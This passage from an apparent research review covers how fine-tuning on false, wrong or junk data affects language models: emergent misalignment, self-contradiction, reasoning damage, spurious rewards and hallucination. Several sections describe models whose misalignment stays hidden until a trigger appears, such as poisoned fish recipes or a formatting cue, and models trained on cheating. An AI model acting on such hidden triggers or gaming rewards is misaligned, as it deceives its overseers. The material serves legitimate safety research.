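A model that fully adopts a falsehood seems to behave better than one that states it while still representing the truth. This supports the HAL part of Musk's argument more than the part about reasoning. It also fits synthetic document finetuning, where the documents describe a world much as the coherent story does. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test that method. They trained only Qwen and Gemma models, using only LoRA and question-and-answer pairs.

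Most of their evidence is correlational. Text that denies a fact the model strongly believes is also more surprising to the model, so it changes the weights more. Such a denial may also suggest a different kind of author, since a person who says the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or trying to annoy someone. Disbelief, surprise and absurdity all increased together across the five grades, so any of them could have caused the misalignment.

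Wang and colleagues' results don't fit the simplest version of the theory either. Training GPT-4o on subtly wrong answers, which it should have found easier to believe, caused slightly more misalignment than training it on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the researchers counted satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and models trained on obvious errors produced more satire.

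The probe results are also hard to reconcile. In the experiments with five grades, the most misaligned models were those whose probes distinguished the trained errors from the truth least well, but in the single-fact experiments they were those whose probes separated truth from falsehood best. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both results as inconsistency between the model's answers and its internal state, but a theory based on the probe alone would have to explain why the relationship reversed.

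Comparing the instruction with the story gives the strongest evidence for the paper's explanation, because the false claim stays the same. But the two sets of answers differed in wording as well as in how much belief they produced. One set came from a model told to be incorrect, and the other from a model told that it was right. A simple word-counting program could tell the two sets apart 89% of the time. Even at the same value of m, models trained on the story were less misaligned, so belief in the truth can't be the only cause.

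The study's control answers were both true and consistent with what the model already believed, so the results don't show whether training a model to correct a strongly held mistake would cause the same harm.

A model that makes a false statement it disbelieves isn't necessarily lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes. A model trained to say that Remain won may have learned only to give that answer to questions about Brexit. Its misbehavior on unrelated questions shows that it learned something broader, but not that it intends to deceive.

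### Contradictions between repeated answers

All the studies so far count how many answers are misaligned. A figure of 20% could mean that the model consistently gives misaligned answers to a fifth of the questions, or that it gives a misaligned answer to every question one time in five. In the second case, the model would often contradict itself, and it would be hard to say which character it had adopted.

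Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 questions and asked each model every question 20 times. A coherent model can still give varied answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. The researchers therefore chose short, clear questions that either have an obvious right answer or involve high stakes. One question is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. A model that declines to answer every time counts as perfectly consistent.

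Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorts the 20 answers into groups so that answers in different groups could not all come sincerely from one agent. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the incoherence score is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

measured in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If 19 agree and one contradicts them, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and H is about 0.20. If they split 12, 5 and 3, the shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which gives

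H = 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.94

Raising e to the power H turns the score into an effective number of positions. For the last split, that number is about 2.6, slightly less than three because the groups are unequal.

The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get this score if, on 30% of the questions, one answer in 20 disagreed with the rest, and it never contradicted itself on the others. The narrowly fine-tuned models, all based on GPT-4.1, scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. The one trained on insecure code reached 0.89. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

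The choice of measure affects whether larger models appear less coherent. Alexander Hägele and colleagues reported that they do, using the share of a model's error that comes from random variation. Graham and colleagues show that a model answering correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1 on this measure, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. The entropy measure gives both the same score. On Hägele and colleagues' data, entropy was lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

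The grouping depends on the judgement of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, but several checks support it. The model sorted test sets with known groups perfectly, and a smaller model agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether a set of answers contained any contradiction. The choice of questions is harder to check. The researchers decided which answers should be obvious, and commercial chatbots learn to give many of these answers in post-training, which could favour the unmodified models.

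Models that contradicted themselves weren't always worse at mathematics. The two least coherent models, one trained on insecure code and the other on cheating at tasks, fell from 94% on school mathematics problems to 78% and 74%. General damage to these models might explain some of their contradictions. But a model trained on harmless facts that jointly match Adolf Hitler's biography scored 95% and was still incoherent. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was, whereas a stable Hitler character would have distinguished between the two questions.

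### What this shows about falsity

The training data in that study were mostly not false. They consisted of insecure code, ways of cheating on tasks, biographical details, crude jokes about defecation and economics answers with a left- or right-wing slant. The study shows that narrow fine-tuning can make a model contradict itself even when the training data contain no false facts. It doesn't show whether false facts would make the contradictions worse, because it had no matched sets of true and false answers.

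Costa and Vicente (2026) used better controls in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They told models to play 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flowers, and to rate moral statements from 0 to 5. They repeated each question ten times and measured how much the ratings varied. Their stability score is 1 divided by the average standard deviation, so a 75% drop means the ratings vary four times as much.

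Training on insecure code lowered stability by 75% on average across four models, but training on secure code lowered it by 60%, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. The answers that varied often did so by two or more points on the scale after insecure code, but mostly by only one point after secure code. None of the models showed a detectable loss on MMLU.

Comparing good and bad medical advice comes closer to comparing true and false statements. In two Qwen models, stability fell by 26% after training on good advice, compared with 38% to 47% after training on bad medical advice or either of two other harmful datasets. The good and bad medical sets were the same size. The extra loss might have occurred because the bad advice was false or because it was dangerous to patients. Testing the effect of falsity alone would require harmless wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and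 colleagues have such answers, but they did not measure how often their models contradicted themselves.

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to any shift towards a bad character. In one Qwen model, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, especially in the last layer. Shifting every character the same way would not have changed the number of directions. This might explain how a model can sound malicious in one answer and ordinary in the next.

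### Mixing in ordinary data

Graham and colleagues tried to make the fine-tuned models more coherent. Adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered incoherence by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but the models remained much less consistent than the unmodified ones. Rewriting the slanted economics answers in the tone of a chatbot made no clear difference on the main questions, but it did make the models as stable as the unmodified ones on a smaller test that varied how users phrased factual questions.

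The third method, mixing the slanted economics answers with an equal number of ordinary examples, worked best and returned coherence to the baseline. Since the slanted answers were still there, this suggests that the narrowness of the data had caused much of the problem. However, the researchers ran only a few trials and did not try the method on their least coherent models.

Ordinary data also reduces misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts harmful advice and ordinary conversations. Five showed almost no misalignment, while the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding ordinary examples throughout training reduced misalignment substantially without making answers less coherent. A small amount of further training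 can also repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code after training it on insecure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

Some of this improvement may be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations and found that GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, 25% were misaligned. The figure was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. These models behaved normally until a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

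The model had apparently learned to limit its bad behavior to certain situations rather than to stop it. Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. With this approach, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Contradictions could remain hidden in the same way. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on a version of the Hitler data that consists mostly of ordinary answers and includes the Hitler answers only with a particular formatting instruction. The model still confused its own identity with the user's whenever that instruction was present. Their 175 questions cover subjects such as values, safety and self-description but not economics, so the models trained on mixed economics data might still contradict themselves when a prompt resembles the slanted answers.

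## Training on wrong solutions and low-quality text

Training on wrong answers to simple questions can change how a model behaves without lowering most of its test scores. But most of those answers are short and contain little reasoning for the model to imitate. Developers also train models on long worked solutions, some containing mistakes, use imperfect graders to reward models, and collect web text that is shallow or sensational. Such data can contain false statements, have steps in the wrong order, or be too short to contain an argument. Experiments that change one of these features at a time suggest that broken structure and brevity often harm reasoning more than scattered false statements do.

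### Wrong numbers and broken steps

Before they answer, recent reasoning models write a long chain of thought in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes go back. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*) taught this habit to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, by fine-tuning it on solutions written by another model. Training on 4,618 solutions with correct final answers raised its average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems from 56.7% to 66.3%.

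They then repeated the training with damaged data. Some versions changed the content of the solutions but kept their order, by using solutions with wrong final answers, replacing digits at random, or removing sentences with phrases such as "wait". Other versions changed the structure. For these, the researchers used a language model to split each chain of thought into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other correct solutions. They left the final write-up after the chain of thought unchanged in these versions.

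| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All "wait" sentences removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

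Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and most of that drop comes from one 30-problem test, on which the model solved three fewer problems. However, a solution with a wrong final answer may be mostly right, with a single mistake near the end.

Replacing digits at random is a harsher test, since it produces statements such as "1 + 1 = 3". But even when 70% of digits are replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. The errors can therefore average out, as they did in the image classifiers trained on random labels. When every digit was replaced, the right digit was no more common than any other, and the model scored far below where it started. It had presumably learned to write random digits, including in its answers. So the content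 of the solutions does matter, but the model can tolerate many random errors.

Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. More than 92% of the resulting model's responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Training on steps from other correct solutions left the model 12 points below the original, even though each step made sense by itself. This model reproduced the phrases of careful reasoning without the connections between steps, so it wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

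Li and colleagues also trained the model on short worked solutions from a public dataset, which hurt accuracy as much as misplaced steps did. Average accuracy fell to 43.8%, 19 points below that of the model trained on long solutions with wrong answers. The short solutions also differed in source and style, so length may not be the only cause.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Solutions written in ordinary language are hard to check step by step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a computer search through it, and a correct path.

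The search algorithm, called A*, decides which square to explore next by calculating

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A square six moves from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, has f = 6 + 7 = 13. The algorithm always explores the square with the lowest f on its list. The record shows each square it adds to the list and each one it explores, so a program can check whether every entry follows the rules.

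The researchers then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze, but kept its correct path. If models benefit from these records because they learn the search procedure, swapping the records should remove the benefit.

The swapped search records worked about as well as the right ones, and sometimes better. On mazes without loops, a model trained on 500,000 paths alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% when trained with the right records and 83.3% with swapped records. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained with the right records scored 56.2% and the one trained with swapped records scored 89.1%. The advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights.

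Even models trained on the right records sometimes found a correct path without a valid search. On the mazes with random walls, 81.1% of one model's correct paths came after a valid record. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, the model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell to 43.4%. Writing a long record, valid or not, may help by giving a small network more computation before it chooses a path.

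These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose model got worse when its training solutions contained steps from other problems. But each swapped search record was complete and in order, whereas Li and colleagues broke the order within each solution. A model trained only on swapped records can also learn that the record never matches the maze, which is harder to learn from mixed data. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some of the records were swapped, but when all of them were swapped it was at least as high as with unswapped data. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

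That conclusion is less secure for models that have already learned language. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on search records written in English, using mazes without loops. On a different type of maze with long corridors, the model scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with the right records and 76.6% with swapped records. The researchers consider this broadly consistent with their main result, because the model scored only 1.3% before training. But training on paths alone is the fairer comparison, and the swapped records did not improve on it. On open, cave-like mazes, the swapped records lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, and the right records lowered it to 53.4%.

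### Rewarding wrong answers

In the previous experiments, the model learned by imitating text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the model's own solutions instead, and the grader is an automatic checker that tests only the final answer. A common method has the model write a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of those rewards

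Here r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely.

This method can raise a model's accuracy even when the rewards do not depend on whether its answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It began with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding each answer at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format raised it by 13.8.

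They also rewarded only incorrect answers. They found the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. The model's score rose by 24.1 points.

Spurious rewards almost never helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo scores mostly stayed flat or fell. The effect on Qwen models was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On that test, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

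### Why random rewards could help

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training with spurious rewards, the model did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After the training, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

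More frequent use of code seems to explain only part of the 21-point gain from random rewards. At the original rates, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the measured score. If the share of answers with code rose to 90% and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the score would be 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%. That is a gain of only about 8 points, so accuracy must also have risen among answers with code, answers without it, or both.

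It is also unclear how random rewards could favour any habit, since on average they push every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that these rewards amplify whatever the model already tends to do because of clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can move the model. Once a token in a rewarded answer reaches 1 + ε times its old probability, training stops pushing it up. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

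Later studies dispute this account. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived limits on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but they found that this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which would rule out an explanation that applies only to Qwen. They note that other researchers found that random rewards do not consistently help and can make reasoning worse.

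*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama, and suggests that they appeared because Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, gives the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

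Contamination would explain why the model had good answers to recall, but not why it failed to recall them before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) concludes that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. The starting score may also have been artificially low. Irrelevant text in the prompt can sometimes raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, and the official chat format substantially lowers it. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to answer well under one particular prompt.

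*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the effect of training with random rewards depends on both the prompt and the starting model. The study used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The instruction can evoke useful behaviour, which some of the random updates can then strengthen.

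In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that do not reflect real improvements in capability. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a model can learn to reason from false information. A random reward contains no false claim, and even when the checker rewards wrong answers, the model still learns from its own reasoning.

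Undeserved rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model can reason badly and still pick the right option, and a model that guesses evenly among four options earns a reward a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that these rewards encourage the model to keep its faulty reasoning, and recommends more options and more convincing wrong ones, so that bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

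### Training on junk posts

Web text is often poor even when it isn't false. A popular social media post, for example, may contain no reasoning. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether further training on such posts damages a trained model.

They drew on a million posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. The first definition used length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second used content. A language model classified posts as junk if they were sensational, superficial or misleading, or if they promoted conspiracy theories, and as high quality if they were accurate and thoughtful. The model's labels matched the labels three human annotators agreed on 76% of the time.

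Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and the training was the same for all sets. The researchers trained four models on raw posts and then on 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers, so that the models could follow requests again. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with different mixtures of junk and control posts. In the science test, the model had to answer difficult school questions step by step. In the long-context test, RULER, the model had to find and combine information in long texts.

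| Share of junk | Science, junk by engagement (%) | RULER, junk by engagement (%) | Science, junk by content (%) | RULER, junk by content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

The original model, given the same instruction training, scored 77.2% and 93.9%. Junk chosen by engagement did more damage as its share of the dataset increased, but junk chosen by content did little damage unless it made up the whole dataset. Other models were less sensitive. Replacing all the control posts with junk chosen by engagement lowered Qwen2.5 7B's science score from 88.0% to 83.5% and Qwen3 4B's from 90.3% to 86.4%.

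The control posts differed from the junk in several ways, so Xing and colleagues also trained the Llama model on an equal amount of general web text. Its science score fell from 77.2% to 66.6%, about half the drop that junk caused. Its RULER score fell only to 90.3%, so junk had a more distinctive effect on long-context skills. When trained on randomly chosen posts, the model scored 66.8% on the science test and 76.4% on RULER.

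The size of the effect also depended on the learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, the RULER score fell to 11.6% with junk posts and 40.3% with control posts. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 87.6% and 91.9%. The exact size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what the same posts would do as a small part of a much larger dataset.

Training on short posts instead of long ones lowered the science score by 10.0 points and the RULER score by 16.9. Training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones lowered the same scores by 16.6 and 13.7 points. The training text did not include the number of likes, so the effect of popularity must come from differences in the text of the posts. The junk posts chosen by engagement were angrier, more negative and more often about the writer, but the experiments do not show whether any of these differences harmed reasoning.

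### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

In 84% of its failures, as classified by another model, the junk-trained model answered without any reasoning, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. Such failures were already common in the control model, so the junk mostly made them more frequent. In a separate count, flawed logic appeared in only 1.6% of the junk-trained model's failures.

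Training on short posts did less damage when they weren't also selected for popularity, so imitation of short posts may not fully explain this. A model trained on short posts of any popularity got 65.7% of the science questions right, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on posts that were both short and popular. In the same count of failures, the first model answered without reasoning in 30% of its failures and the second in 75%.

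Asking the junk-trained model to criticise and revise its own answers raised its error rate. Critiques from a stronger model worked better, and after six rounds the junk-trained model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But these critiques also corrected facts and logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that the junk-trained model had kept its full ability to reason.

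Further training repaired some tasks better than others. Xing and colleagues trained on up to 50,000 instructions with answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried more training on clean web text, but it helped less. On the science test, the best repaired model was still 17.3 points below the original, compared with 20 points before the repair. On RULER, the gap shrank from about 23 points to 9.

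Xing and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting damage. Their experiments show that the damage can survive a modest amount of ordinary training, but they don't show whether a developer could remove it with better-targeted data. The repair was small compared with the original training of a commercial chat model, and it used general instructions rather than long reasoning examples.

### When bad data helps

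Removing all toxic text from pre-training data can make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models pre-trained on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly in their activations. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. A developer can suppress an unwanted feature more precisely if the model represents it separately from other features. The benefit may reverse if there is too much toxic text.

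This finding concerns conduct rather than reasoning, and toxic text need not be false. But mistakes can also be useful in reasoning data when the next step corrects them. Li and colleagues deleted every step of the chain of thought, leaving a correct solution with a detailed explanation, and the model trained on it did worse than the original. They argue that training needs to include examples of dead ends and errors followed by corrections.

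### Form and truth

These experiments give uneven support to the idea that models copy the form of reasoning more than its truth. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence, because correct steps in the wrong order did more harm than many wrong digits. But the form that mattered included logical order, with each step building on the last, and that order is part of what makes reasoning valid. The model trained on shuffled steps copied only the style of reasoning and did not improve.

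The maze results go further, since the search records helped even when they had nothing to do with the maze, but this held mainly for small models trained from scratch on a single task. The reward experiments largely concern habits and memories a model already has. The junk-trained models seemed to copy the brevity of their training text, but Xing and colleagues did not compare true posts with false ones. Junk chosen by engagement, without regard to truth, did more harm than junk chosen partly for being misleading, which suggests falsity was not the main cause.

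Most of the errors in the wrong solutions probably varied from one example to the next. Long, orderly solutions that all use the same false method might do more harm than scattered wrong digits. In Krestnikov's small models, a consistent false rule did more harm than scattered errors. The orderly structure that helps a model learn to reason would also help it learn the false method.

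## Confidence and calibration after training on unfamiliar or false facts

The experiments with wrong solutions and junk posts mostly measured accuracy. But a model can get worse at judging how likely it is to be right without becoming less accurate. Training a model to accept a falsehood makes it misjudge at least that claim. Training on true facts can also cause confident errors, especially if the facts are new to the model.

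### The price of a forced answer

Suppose a model's evidence supports each of 100 claims equally well, and 90 of them are true. The best probability to give each claim is 0.9, and the expected log loss is then

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats

If training forces the model to give each claim a probability of 0.05, the expected loss rises to

−0.9 ln 0.05 − 0.1 ln 0.95 = 2.70 nats

Overconfidence in the right direction increases expected loss much less. A model that assigns each claim a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.47 nats. These figures cover only the forced claims, so they aren't evidence that the model will misjudge anything else.

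Ordinary training can also force a model to be confident, although *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that the cross-entropy loss favours calibrated probabilities when the training data are representative.

A fine-tuning dataset, however, usually gives each question a single answer. The loss on that answer keeps falling until its probability reaches 1. If the evidence supports the answer with a probability of only 0.6, a model that assigns it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that assigns it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The data doesn't show that the answer was doubtful, and after several passes through the data the model can memorise it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well models' confidence scores tracked the quality of their answers over ten passes, and found that one more pass could lower this measure by as much as 0.29.

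### New facts and old knowledge

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning new facts makes a model hallucinate about things it already knew. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on simple questions about people, places and works, all with true answers.

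They first sorted facts by how reliably the model answered questions about them. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right for some but not all. It was "weakly known" if the most probable answer was never right but at least one random sample was, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong.

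The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of facts from each grade. They tested each copy when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and again after 50 passes, when it had memorised all its training answers.

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early (%) | All test questions, 50 passes (%) | Highly known facts, stopped early (%) | Highly known facts, 50 passes (%) |
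|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Stopping training early prevented most of the damage because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, the model had learned most of the known facts in a mixed dataset but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, removing them helped a lot.

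Across all the mixtures, a linear formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

A similar formula held for kinds of question absent from training, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented this decline. The model answered 58.7% of test questions when training was stopped early and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of its answers were correct in both cases. Gekhman and colleagues measured errors rather than stated confidence, and used only one model.

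### Interference between similar names

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models but found a different main cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when they trained only on known facts.

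The researchers then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the model had just learned to answer every question, both kinds should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

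The explanation is similar to the one for how knowledge editing disturbs other facts. If a model stores each fact under a key, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. Names that were partly realistic and partly random caused intermediate losses, as this explanation predicts.

This may also help reconcile these results with those of Clemente and colleagues, who found that training on 1,000 fictional facts did little harm to a model's existing knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues saw losses of only several points with 1,000 realistic names, and much larger losses with more names.

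Self-distillation reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as without self-distillation. Training only the attention layers also protected old knowledge, but mainly because the model then learned just 1% of the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that accuracy also depends on the mix of new and known facts within each type of fact. They taught models facts about invented people, such as birth years and universities. When every training fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the data prevented much of this drop. Models that had learned new facts attended less to the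 person's name in the question, and a final round of training on known facts largely restored both attention and accuracy.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) also saw models quickly lose old facts when fine-tuned on facts about new people. They found little change in the models' attention and traced the damage to the feed-forward layers instead. Their models were small and trained from scratch on invented biographies, which may explain the disagreement.

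Their study also found that as soon as a model began to learn facts about individuals, it began making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its probabilities carried some information about what it had learned.

### How one new fact leaks

Training on a single text can affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" to describe polluted water, sand and human skin.

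The researchers repeated this with 1,320 short texts, training on each one separately. The texts ranged from true statements to falsehoods and scrambled words, and each contained one of 12 keywords. For each text they calculated a priming score, the average of

P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. A high score doesn't always mean a likely error, because a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a score of 100 but leaves the keyword improbable.

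The best predictor of leakage was how surprising the keyword was in its original text. Keywords leaked little if the model had given them a probability above about 0.001, and much more if it was lower. This pattern appeared after just three exposures, even when they were 20 training steps apart.

Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes leakage by adding intermediate explanations to the texts that leaked most, which made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama models, and the models still learned the original texts. Surprise seems to explain much of the leakage, but the researchers did not compare true and false texts that were equally surprising. They also found that discarding the largest 8% of weight updates reduced the median score by 96% in PaLM 2, though they don't know why.

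### Learning how to guess

Training on unfamiliar facts also affects what a model does when it doesn't know an answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it learns which answers such questions usually have, and later gives those answers to other unfamiliar questions.

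Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different multiple-choice datasets. In the first dataset, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

Training on single answers therefore doesn't always push probabilities towards 0 or 1 on new questions. The first model's even spread was reasonable, since it had not learned the answers. But when a model with such a spread has to write an answer, it produces just one and may state it as plainly as a fact it has learned.

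In an experiment with short-answer questions, Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know". The model then output this mostly for unfamiliar test questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions instead, the model output it whether or not a test question was familiar.

### Errors from true text

Confident errors can arise even without any fine-tuning or false text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training. They compare writing valid statements with judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements come from true training text and half are random errors. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E,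 where E is the number of possible errors. The bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

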